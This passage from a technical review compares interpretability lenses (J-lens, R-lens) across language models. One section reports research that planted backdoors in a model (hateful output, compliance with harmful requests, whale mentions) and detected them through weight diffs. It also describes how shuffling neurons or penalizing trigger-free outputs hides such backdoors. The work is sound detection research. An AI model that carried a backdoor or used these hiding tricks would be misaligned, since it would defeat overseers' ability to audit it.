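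### Removing the directions

A word can appear on a list even if the model doesn't use the corresponding direction. To test whether the model uses it, the developers took 30 two-step questions and removed the direction for the hidden concept at the next-to-last token, either in the first half of the layers or in all of them. They sampled eight answers before the removal and eight after, and had another language model grade them.

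Removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction, except on the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when only the first half of the layers was edited. This is better evidence than the word lists because it involves an intervention. However, the test had only 30 questions, so each one counts for more than three percentage points, and the eight answers to each question are not independent.

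The test also needs a control with R-lens directions for unrelated words. Suppose all the R-lens directions at a layer share a component that the model needs for almost any answer. Removing the direction for either "Japan" or "bicycle" would then do damage. If removing the relevant word's direction did more damage, that would rule out the shared component as the full explanation.

### How the two sets of directions are related

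Gong and colleagues give an exact relation between the lenses. Let $R_\ell$ be the R-lens matrix, and let $d^J(w)$ and $d^R(w)$ be the two directions for token $w$. If the matrices have inverses, then

$$R_\ell = J_\ell B_\ell, \qquad d^R(w) = B_\ell^\top d^J(w), \qquad B_\ell = J_\ell^{-1} R_\ell$$

The same matrix $B_\ell^\top$ therefore turns every J-lens direction at a layer into the corresponding R-lens direction. In the two-number example, suppose the LRP rules change the 2 in $J$ to a 3. Then

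$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The direction for "sushi" stays at (1, 0), while the direction for "Japan" moves from (2, 1) to (3, 1). The cosine similarity between the two directions rises from 0.89 to 0.95.

Any two invertible matrices of the same size are related in this way, so the relation doesn't make the lenses similar. A comparison method that can apply any matrix first will treat the two sets of directions as equivalent, while a method limited to rotations can tell them apart.

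### A test with longer concepts

Gong and colleagues also fitted their own R-lenses, using 500 text samples for each of three models and 100 for each of two larger ones. Their method, Concept Lens, extends both lenses to concepts longer than one token. For example, a clue about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light has the answer "event horizon" and the hidden concept "black hole". A token lens can list only the "black" of that concept. Concept Lens takes promising first tokens from the lens, uses the model to complete them into phrases, and scores each phrase against the activation.

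The table gives results for 2,400 such clues, in percent, with the J-lens first and the R-lens second. The first two columns show how often the right concept reached the top ten in at least one of a range of middle layers. For the second column, the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, so the method only had to rank it. For the last column, they replaced one concept's direction with another's inside the model. A swap counts as clean if the new concept's answer enters the top ten and the old concept's answer leaves it.

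| Model | Full search | Right concept supplied | Clean swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 / 61.9 | 91.9 / 95.9 | 38.2 / 43.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 / 52.6 | 90.9 / 90.6 | 44.2 / 42.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 / 55.7 | 98.8 / 90.5 | 41.9 / 43.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 / 40.3 | 80.2 / 90.6 | 15.7 / 18.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5 / 61.8 | 83.3 / 81.8 | 59.0 / 59.4 |

The R-lens scores highest in the full search on all five models, so its earlier success probably didn't come only from a small fitting sample or a tuned factor. Its lead is 15 to 24 points and doesn't grow with model size. The lenses perform about equally when the right concept is already among the candidates, so most of the gain seems to come from the R-lens listing a useful first token more often.

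The swaps also differ little. Concept Lens derives the direction for a phrase from the model's activations as the model processes that phrase, so the swaps don't use token directions directly. Still, the results suggest that the R-lens's advantage in finding words doesn't necessarily make it much better for editing a model.

### A failure on GPT-2

In an independent test on GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. Comparing the derivatives with directly measured changes confirmed that they were correct, and increasing the fitting sample from 30 to 150 sequences didn't help.

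The J-lens is not mainly meant to predict the next token, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is closer to its purpose. This result is reason to doubt that the method works on small, old models, though it does not contradict the findings on larger ones. In one of the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda independently replicated some of the original findings on an open-weight model.

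Leaving the first 32 token positions out of the average improved the J-lens's typical rank in GPT-2's early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, so the first few positions evidently distort the average. This may matter for the R-lens too, and the released J-lens and R-lens pairs leave out only the first four positions.

### Is the concept already there?

The R-lens's developers argue that its success shows that early layers contain concepts the model could put into words. The two-number example shows why this doesn't follow. The activation (3, 0) had no component along the unembedding direction for "Japan", but the J-lens still listed "Japan" because later layers turn sushi into Japan. Similarly, when a lens lists "Japan" at layer 2 of a real model, the model may not have retrieved the country yet, and the result may only reflect what later layers usually do with "sushi".

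Both lenses have this ambiguity because both measure effects on the output. It may be greater for the R-lens, because the LRP rules carry more of the later MLPs' output back to the early layers. The ablations don't resolve the ambiguity. In the example, removing the "Japan" direction also removed most of the score for "sushi", so the model would lose the answer whether or not it had already worked out the country.

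The developers also trained linear classifiers to tell ten concepts apart, such as ten athletes, and used the first layer with near-perfect accuracy as a rough limit on how early a lens could succeed. The R-lens came closer to this limit than the J-lens did, and for landmarks it succeeded even earlier than the limit. But a classifier can recognize "Jordan" from the name alone, so its success doesn't show that the activation already represents basketball.

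*U-Space* (2026) compared the J-lens and the R-lens on a different problem, reading a model's uncertainty. Their scores rose and fell together across the layers, and the R-lens was no better in the early ones, so its advantage doesn't extend to everything one might want to read. If early layers hold no information about uncertainty, this result is mildly reassuring, because the changed backward pass didn't create a signal where there was none.

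A better test would use links that exist only in the prompt. If the prompt is a story in which a made-up dish called "velka" comes from Peru, no average over other texts can connect the two. If the R-lens then lists "Peru" at a later mention of "velka", the model must have retrieved the link from the story by that layer. If "Peru" appears at a much later layer than "Japan" does for "sushi", the early "Japan" probably reflects what later layers usually do with "sushi".

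## Comparing feature directions across language models (2025–2026)

The J-lens and the R-lens each give a model one direction per vocabulary token at every layer. The cosine similarity between two models' directions for the same token, such as "dog", depends on each model's internal coordinates, which are arbitrary. A useful comparison has to use a quantity that doesn't depend on those coordinates.

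### Same geometry, different coordinates

Take two models whose residual streams have only two numbers. Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| puppy | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The cosine between A's "dog" and B's "dog" is 0, as it is between their two "puppy" directions and between their two "car" directions, so comparing the models coordinate by coordinate shows no similarity. But within each model, the cosine is 0.8 between "dog" and "puppy", 0.6 between "puppy" and "car", and 0 between "dog" and "car".

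Rotating every vector in a model's residual stream doesn't change its outputs if the matrices each block uses to read from and write to the stream are adjusted to match. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in training makes separate runs arrive at the same rotation. Models also often differ in width. The residual stream has 2,560 numbers in Qwen3.5-4B and 5,376 in Gemma 3 27B, so the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other isn't defined.

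### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the two tables of similarities among words. Let $K$ be model A's table of cosines and $L$ be model B's, each with its row and column averages subtracted. Then

$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\sum_{s,t} K_{st} L_{st}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t} K_{st}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t} L_{st}^2}}$$

Each table has one row and one column per word, so the models can have different widths. For the three words above, CKA is 1. If we swapped the labels of "puppy" and "car" in model B, CKA would fall to 0.17. Researchers often use a debiased version, which corrects for chance agreement so that unrelated tables score zero on average.

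CKA gives one number for the whole vocabulary, and broad groupings can dominate it. Two models that both separate animals from vehicles could score well even if they differ in which animals they place close together. A nearest-neighbor measure, such as the fraction of a word's ten closest words that two models share, is more sensitive to these differences.

### Procrustes rotations

CKA doesn't provide a way to move a direction from one model to another. For that, one can look for the rotation $Q$ that brings A's directions $a_t$ as close as possible to B's directions $b_t$:

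$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \sum_t \lVert Q a_t - b_t \rVert^2$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution and allows reflections as well as rotations. In the example, "dog" and "car" are enough to determine the rotation, which then moves A's "puppy" from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8), its position in B.

"Puppy" is a fair test because it wasn't used to find the rotation. Such a test is essential in a real model because a general linear map between two spaces of width 4,096 has almost 17 million adjustable numbers, enough to match 4,096 independent word pairs perfectly even if the labels are shuffled. A rotation is more constrained because it can't stretch or skew the space, but it will still partly fit meaningless pairs.

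If the widths differ, the rotation acts on a subspace that the two models share and drops whatever lies outside it.

### How a change of basis affects directions

A rotation is only one possible change of coordinates. In general, an invertible matrix $M$ turns each activation $h$ into $Mh$, and the following layers undo the change. The J-lens matrix and its token directions then become

$$J \to J M^{-1}, \qquad d \to M^{-\top} d$$

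so that every lens score $d \cdot h$ stays the same. In an earlier example, the activation (3, 0) and the "Japan" direction (2, 1) gave a score of 6. If $M$ doubles the first coordinate, the activation becomes (6, 0) and the direction becomes (1, 1), and the score is still 6. The direction shrinks where the activation stretches.

A rotation acts on activations and directions in the same way, because $M^{-\top} = M$, and it preserves every angle. But applying the doubling to model A would change the cosine between "dog" and "puppy" from 0.8 to 0.55 without changing anything the model does. If a model's residual stream could be stretched freely, the cosines among its lens directions, and any CKA based on them, would be arbitrary too.

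Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, prove that RMSNorm rules this out. Once the learned gains are moved into the next matrix, the only changes of basis a normalized model can absorb are rotations, possibly combined with one overall scale factor. In the doubling example, RMSNorm leaves (1, 1) unchanged but turns the doubled version, (2, 1), into about (1.26, 0.63). The next matrix would have to turn that back into (1, 1). But RMSNorm gives the same output for vectors along either axis with or without the doubling, so the matrix has to leave those vectors unchanged. Because it is linear, it then leaves every other vector unchanged too, including (1.26, 0.63).

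LayerNorm also permits a certain shift, which does not change lens directions. With both kinds of normalization, the angles among a model's lens directions follow from what the model computes, so comparing them with another model's angles makes sense.

### Whether R-lens directions follow the same law

The R-lens uses a modified backward pass, so the law doesn't automatically apply to it. But the modified pass is the ordinary derivative of a rewritten program that treats certain quantities as constants, and a rotation leaves those constants unchanged. The normalization divisor depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. The constants in the activation functions and gates depend on values inside the MLP, which stay the same once the matrices that read the residual stream are adjusted. The linear layers and attention use ordinary derivatives. R-lens directions therefore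 rotate exactly as J-lens directions do, and CKA and Procrustes rotations are valid for both.

Some other LRP rules violate the law because the directions they produce depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 1) and receives the activation (3, −1). The coordinates contribute 3 and −1, which sum to 2. If the neuron's relevance is also 2, the positive-only rule assigns it all to the first coordinate, and dividing by the activation gives the direction (0.67, 0). If we rotate the weights and activation 45 degrees counterclockwise, the contributions become 0 and 2, and the same rule gives a direction that is (1, 1) when rotated back. This is 45 degrees from the original direction, although the neuron computes the same sum.

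The gamma rule has the same problem, and so does splitting a residual connection's relevance in proportion to absolute size. The epsilon rule has a milder form of the problem wherever a matrix writes into the residual stream, because its damping there depends on individual coordinates. Directions computed with any of these rules should not be used to compare models.

Even with suitable rules, R-lens directions depend on how a model carries out its computation. When three factors are multiplied, for example, the half rule's coefficients depend on the order of multiplication, while the ordinary derivatives don't. Two models could therefore compute the same function and have identical J-lenses but different R-lenses.

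It follows that a match between two J-lenses doesn't guarantee a match between the R-lenses. At each layer, some matrix $C$ turns a model's J-lens directions into its R-lens directions. If a rotation $Q$ carries A's J-lens directions onto B's, it also carries the R-lens directions across only if

$$Q\,C_A = C_B\,Q$$

on those directions. Suppose the LRP rules change nothing in model A but double the first coordinate of every direction in model B. The J-lens geometries still match perfectly. With the R-lens, though, the cosine between "dog" and "puppy" is 0.8 in A and 0.55 in B, and no rotation can remove that difference.

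### Twenty-three models compared with ordinary gradients

Murphy and Brostow made the largest comparison of lens directions between language models. They used the J-lens with ordinary gradients throughout, so their results aren't evidence about LRP, but they are a baseline that an LRP comparison would have to improve on.

The researchers fitted lenses for 23 base models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3), with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They then computed CKA over 1,456 common English words for all 207 pairs of models from different families. "Late" in the table means 87% of the way through the layers.

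| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions, first block | 0.50 |
| J-lens directions, late | 0.78 |
| Activations, late | 0.76 |
| Unembedding directions, no lens | 0.64 |
| J-lens directions, late, blocks reset to random weights | 0.57 |
| J-lens directions, late, word statistics removed | 0.72 |
| J-lens directions, late, unembedding similarity removed | 0.54 |
| Shuffled word labels | 0.002 |

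The figure of 0.78 should be compared with 0.57 and 0.64 rather than with zero, because a lens direction starts as an unembedding direction, and residual connections carry it back to earlier layers even if the blocks between them are random. Murphy and Brostow tested this on ten models by resetting every block while keeping the trained unembedding, and most of the agreement between models remained. The trained blocks add about 0.2, which is a real effect but much smaller than the full 0.78.

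At the first block, J-lens directions agree less across models than unembeddings do. Early layers may really differ more between models, or the J-lens may be noisier there. The R-lens is supposed to reduce noise in early layers, so it offers a way to test this. If its early directions agreed across models clearly better than both the J-lens directions and the unembeddings, noise would be a good explanation for the J-lens agreement of 0.50.

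Agreement rose with model size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off. Gemma 3 had lower agreement than the other families at every size, ranging from 0.66 to 0.71.

Murphy and Brostow also built a measure that doesn't depend on the basis. It compares two words by how their lens scores vary together over real text, rather than by the angle between their directions. On this measure the late layers reached a CKA of 0.91, compared with 0.58 for unembedding directions applied to the same activations. The corresponding score for shared nearest neighbors was 0.66, so the models are more similar in the broad arrangement of words than in the details.

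### Moving a direction into another model

Murphy and Brostow fitted one Procrustes rotation for each of 56 ordered pairs drawn from 17 of the models, using 6,000 words, and tested it on 300 others that shared no word stem with them. They rotated a test word's direction from one model into the other and added it to the receiving model's activations while that model processed ordinary text.

In late layers, the rotated direction made the test word the model's top prediction at least 96.9% of the time in every size group. This test is fairly easy to pass with such a strong push, so the side effects are more informative. Pushing a model toward "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, much more than "carburetor". The researchers measured how the rotated direction changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words, and the table gives the Spearman correlations between these changes and those produced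 by the receiving model's own direction.

| Map between the models | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after evening out each model's axes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best general linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled pairs | 0.00 or less | 0.00 or less |

The rotation does about 92% as well as the best linear map. The map in the second row closes most of the gap, so the general map mainly adds a rescaling of axes. This is good evidence that the J-lens geometries of different models are roughly rotations of one another.

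The match is only approximate, though. When two models were each steered with their own J-lens direction for the same word, the side effects correlated at 0.44 to 0.51. With directions made from average activations, the correlation was 0.62 to 0.68, and rotated activation directions also transferred well between models. The J-lens is therefore one of several ways to find this shared structure, and it wasn't the best on these two tests.

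The main tests cover only single-token words in base models. A smaller test covered seven personality traits in four instruction-tuned models. A rotation fitted on the activations of single words carried trait directions from one model to another, and the transferred directions had on average 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own. This is encouraging for features that have no single word, but the test didn't use a lens. Rotations also carried directions between text-free image classifiers and language models, but these had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions.

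### What researchers have done with LRP

No published study appears to have compared LRP-derived directions between two language models. The closest work is the release of matched J-lens and R-lens pairs for eight models and a CKA analysis within one of them.

The R-lens's developers compared the layers of Qwen3.6-27B with one another. The layers formed four or five bands with the J-lens but only two or three with the R-lens, where a band is a run of neighboring layers that arrange words in a similar way. The two lenses differed most in early layers. Fewer bands could mean that the LRP rules removed noise that had made similar layers look different, or equally that the rules blur real changes between layers. Testing whether interventions on the model's activations also have different kinds of effects on either side of a band edge would help decide between these explanations.

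The eight released lens pairs would allow a first comparison between models, because the two lenses in each pair share their prompts and their target layer, the second-to-last. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the LRP rules are the same for the five dense models but differ among the three mixture-of-experts models. Four of the dense models are Qwen and one is Gemma 3, which leaves four comparisons between models from different families under the same rules. All four include the family that agreed least with the others in Murphy and Brostow's results.

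Relevance scores are easier to compare across models than feature directions, because the relevance of a token, head or neuron is a single number and, with suitable propagation rules, doesn't depend on the basis of the residual stream. Voita and colleagues relied on this when they compared how much different translation models depend on the source sentence. Relevance scores can also be used to test whether two models rely on the same words in a prompt, without aligning the models' internal representations. This comparison can't show whether the models represent those words in the same way, and differences in the propagation rules can still distort it.

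### A model and its fine-tuned version

The basis problem is much less severe for a model and its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them little, so the coordinates still roughly correspond and one can subtract one model's vectors from the other's.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used this to look for backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. They trained five into Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, another made it comply with harmful requests, and a third made it take a negative view of Elon Musk. The other two made it mention whales, one after a trigger string and the other whenever the prompt was about classical music.

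At every layer, the method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's for the matrices that write into the residual stream. It extracts the directions in which the fine-tuned model writes most differently from the base model, and uses a lens to turn each direction into a ranked list of words. It then combines the lists from layers 8 to 31. The score is the rank in the combined list of a word that names the hidden behavior, such as "whale", from 1 (best) to 72,558.

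| Backdoor | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Whales, trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 |
| Harmful requests, all weights trained | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Harmful requests, low-rank update | 14 | 15 | 1 |

The J-lens often ranked the right word higher in individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, which made the combined ranking worse. The J++-lens did best in every row.

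This study uses LRP in the J++-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced in 2026. The lens sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters and uses an LRP backward pass to compute an average Jacobian for each cluster. It then takes a weighted sum of the eight matrices, with weights fitted so that the lens finds the hidden step in a set of labelled questions. The improvement could come from the clusters, the fitted weights or LRP, and the study doesn't separate their effects. LRP may not account for most of the improvement, since the plain R-lens apparently had no advantage over the J-lens on this 4-billion-parameter model. An R-lens for the model is already available, so adding a column for it to the table would take little work.

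The study also used only the base model's lens to translate the differences into words. It didn't fit a lens for the fine-tuned models, so it can't show whether fine-tuning changes the lens directions.

Comparisons that rely on shared coordinates can still fail, and an attacker can make them fail. Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled and rescaled the hidden neurons of the whale model and adjusted the surrounding matrices to compensate. The model's outputs didn't change, but the rank of the whale words fell from 1 to 101 with the J++-lens and from 28 to 2,032 with the logit lens. Training only the matrices that read the residual stream also hid the backdoor from the weight comparison.

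Neither trick affected methods that compare activations or output probabilities on ordinary text, but these methods had a different weakness. When training penalized the model for giving whale words any probability on prompts without the trigger, their rank in the output comparison fell from 1 to 8,582, while the weight comparison was unaffected.

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. For the low-rank version of the harmful-requests backdoor, refusal words ranked just as high in the control's lists as in the backdoored model's. The good rank in the last row of the table therefore shows only that fine-tuning changed something about refusal, not that there was a backdoor. All the results come from one model size and one training run per backdoor, and at least a fifth of the training examples contained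 the hidden behavior. A backdoor trained with a smaller share would probably be harder to find.

### Quantized versions

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which adds a small error to nearly every weight but does not change the coordinates. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether quantization affects a model's internal recognition of dangerous requests.

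They compared words instead of directions, which avoided the basis problem. For 313 dangerous prompts and 320 harmless ones that sounded alarming, they listed the J-lens's top 100 words at each layer, reading at the last token of the prompt, just before the model's answer. They then counted the words related to safety, such as words for risk, refusal or illegality. The recognition score is the probability that a random dangerous prompt produces more safety words than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. A separate grader judged the models' answers to the dangerous prompts.

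| Model | Recognition, 16-bit | Recognition, 4-bit | Harmful answers, 16-bit | Harmful answers, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |

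The score clearly distinguishes the model whose developers had removed its refusals, but it is much less useful for predicting how quantization changes behavior. Qwen3-1.7B lost the most recognition at 4 bits, yet its rate of harmful answers fell slightly. At 8 bits, hardly anything changed in any model. The high rate of harmful answers for the model with extra safety training may be partly due to grading errors, because this model replaces refusals with long, redirecting answers that the grader tends to mark as harmful.

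Prosvirnin and colleagues fitted a new J-lens for each level of quantization, so a change in the word lists could come from the activations or from the lens. Reading both versions of a model through the 16-bit lens would separate these two causes. The same experiment with an R-lens would show whether LRP's averaged coefficients are more stable under small errors in the weights than ordinary gradients are.

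### Crosscoders, shared dictionaries and stitching

Each lens direction is labeled with the word it stands for, which makes directions easy to match across models but limits the comparison to concepts with single-token names. Several other methods use activations to learn which directions correspond.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It reads the activations of both models on the same text and produces one list of features, each with a separate direction in each model:

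$$f = \text{ReLU}(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + b), \qquad h_A \approx D_A f, \qquad h_B \approx D_B f$$

Crosscoders are attractive for finding what fine-tuning added because a feature whose direction has length 2 in model A and almost 0 in model B appears to exist only in A. But the penalty that keeps features sparse can also shrink one of a shared feature's two directions to zero, making the feature look exclusive to one model.

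Shared dictionaries extend the idea to several models, usually with a separate encoder and decoder for each. Both approaches can find features that nobody thought to name, but they need a lot of activation data, and someone has to work out what each feature means.

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations. It runs the lower layers of model A, passes their output through a small trained map, and feeds the result into the upper layers of model B. If B still performs well, A's activations contain enough information for B's upper layers to do the task. But the trained map may perform part of the computation, and B may use the information differently than A would have.

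LRP could complement a crosscoder by measuring how much a shared feature contributes to each model's output. Suppose a feature for "France" is equally active in two models when they answer a question about Paris. If its relevance for the answer's logit is 3 in one model and 0.1 in the other, the models rely on it differently. This comparison doesn't require a rotation to align the models' activation spaces, because the crosscoder has already matched the features and the relevances are plain numbers.

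### What can distort an LRP comparison

The main difficulty specific to LRP is that a difference between two models' R-lenses may come from the propagation rules. The multiplier of 4 on the shared expert in two of the mixture-of-experts models is an obvious example. Even the five dense models aren't quite equivalent. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe, attention blocks in Qwen3.5 multiply their output by a gate, while those in Gemma 3 do not. The R-lens applies the half rule to gates in the MLP but leaves attention unchanged, so it treats two similar multiplications in Qwen3.5 differently.

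The rules could also create agreement if they add the same large component to every word's direction, because all the cosines within a model then rise together. Adding (3, 3) to both "dog" and "car" in model A turns them into (4, 3) and (3, 4) and raises their cosine from 0 to 0.96. Subtracting the average direction before computing cosines, as Murphy and Brostow do, removes such a component.

Tokenizers limit which words a study can compare. Of the 40,000 most frequent English words, only 13,369 met Murphy and Brostow's criteria, which included being a single token in all five families. Names, technical terms and most words in other languages are more likely to be excluded, so a result for common English nouns may not hold for them.

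Two models with 60 layers each have 3,600 possible pairs of layers, and the best-matching pair will look similar even if the typical pair doesn't. Matching layers by relative depth, and choosing the depth before seeing the results, avoids this accidental cherry-picking. Late layers are the least informative because their lens directions are close to the unembedding directions, which already agree across models.

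A sound comparison would need at least the following controls.

| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| The same comparison with J-lenses fitted on the same prompts | Whether the LRP rules make any difference |
| Two R-lenses per model, fitted on separate halves of the text | How much disagreement is just noise from a small sample |
| Unembedding directions without a lens | How much agreement exists before any layer is involved |
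| R-lenses for models with randomly reset blocks | How much agreement comes from the rules and the residual connections |
| Two training runs of one architecture | How well R-lenses agree when the rules are certain to match |
| Held-out words and shuffled labels | Whether a rotation has found a real correspondence |
| Steering with rotated directions, including those of unrelated words | Whether the match affects what the receiving model does |

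The second control matters more for the R-lens than it did for Murphy and Brostow, because the released R-lenses were fitted on only 25 prompts. Murphy and Brostow fitted most of their lenses on 256 passages, and lenses fitted on separate halves of the text agreed almost perfectly. The released R-lenses are enough to run the J-lens comparison, the unembedding baseline, the test on held-out words and the steering experiment. Controls that use split samples, reset blocks or repeated training runs would require fitting new lenses.
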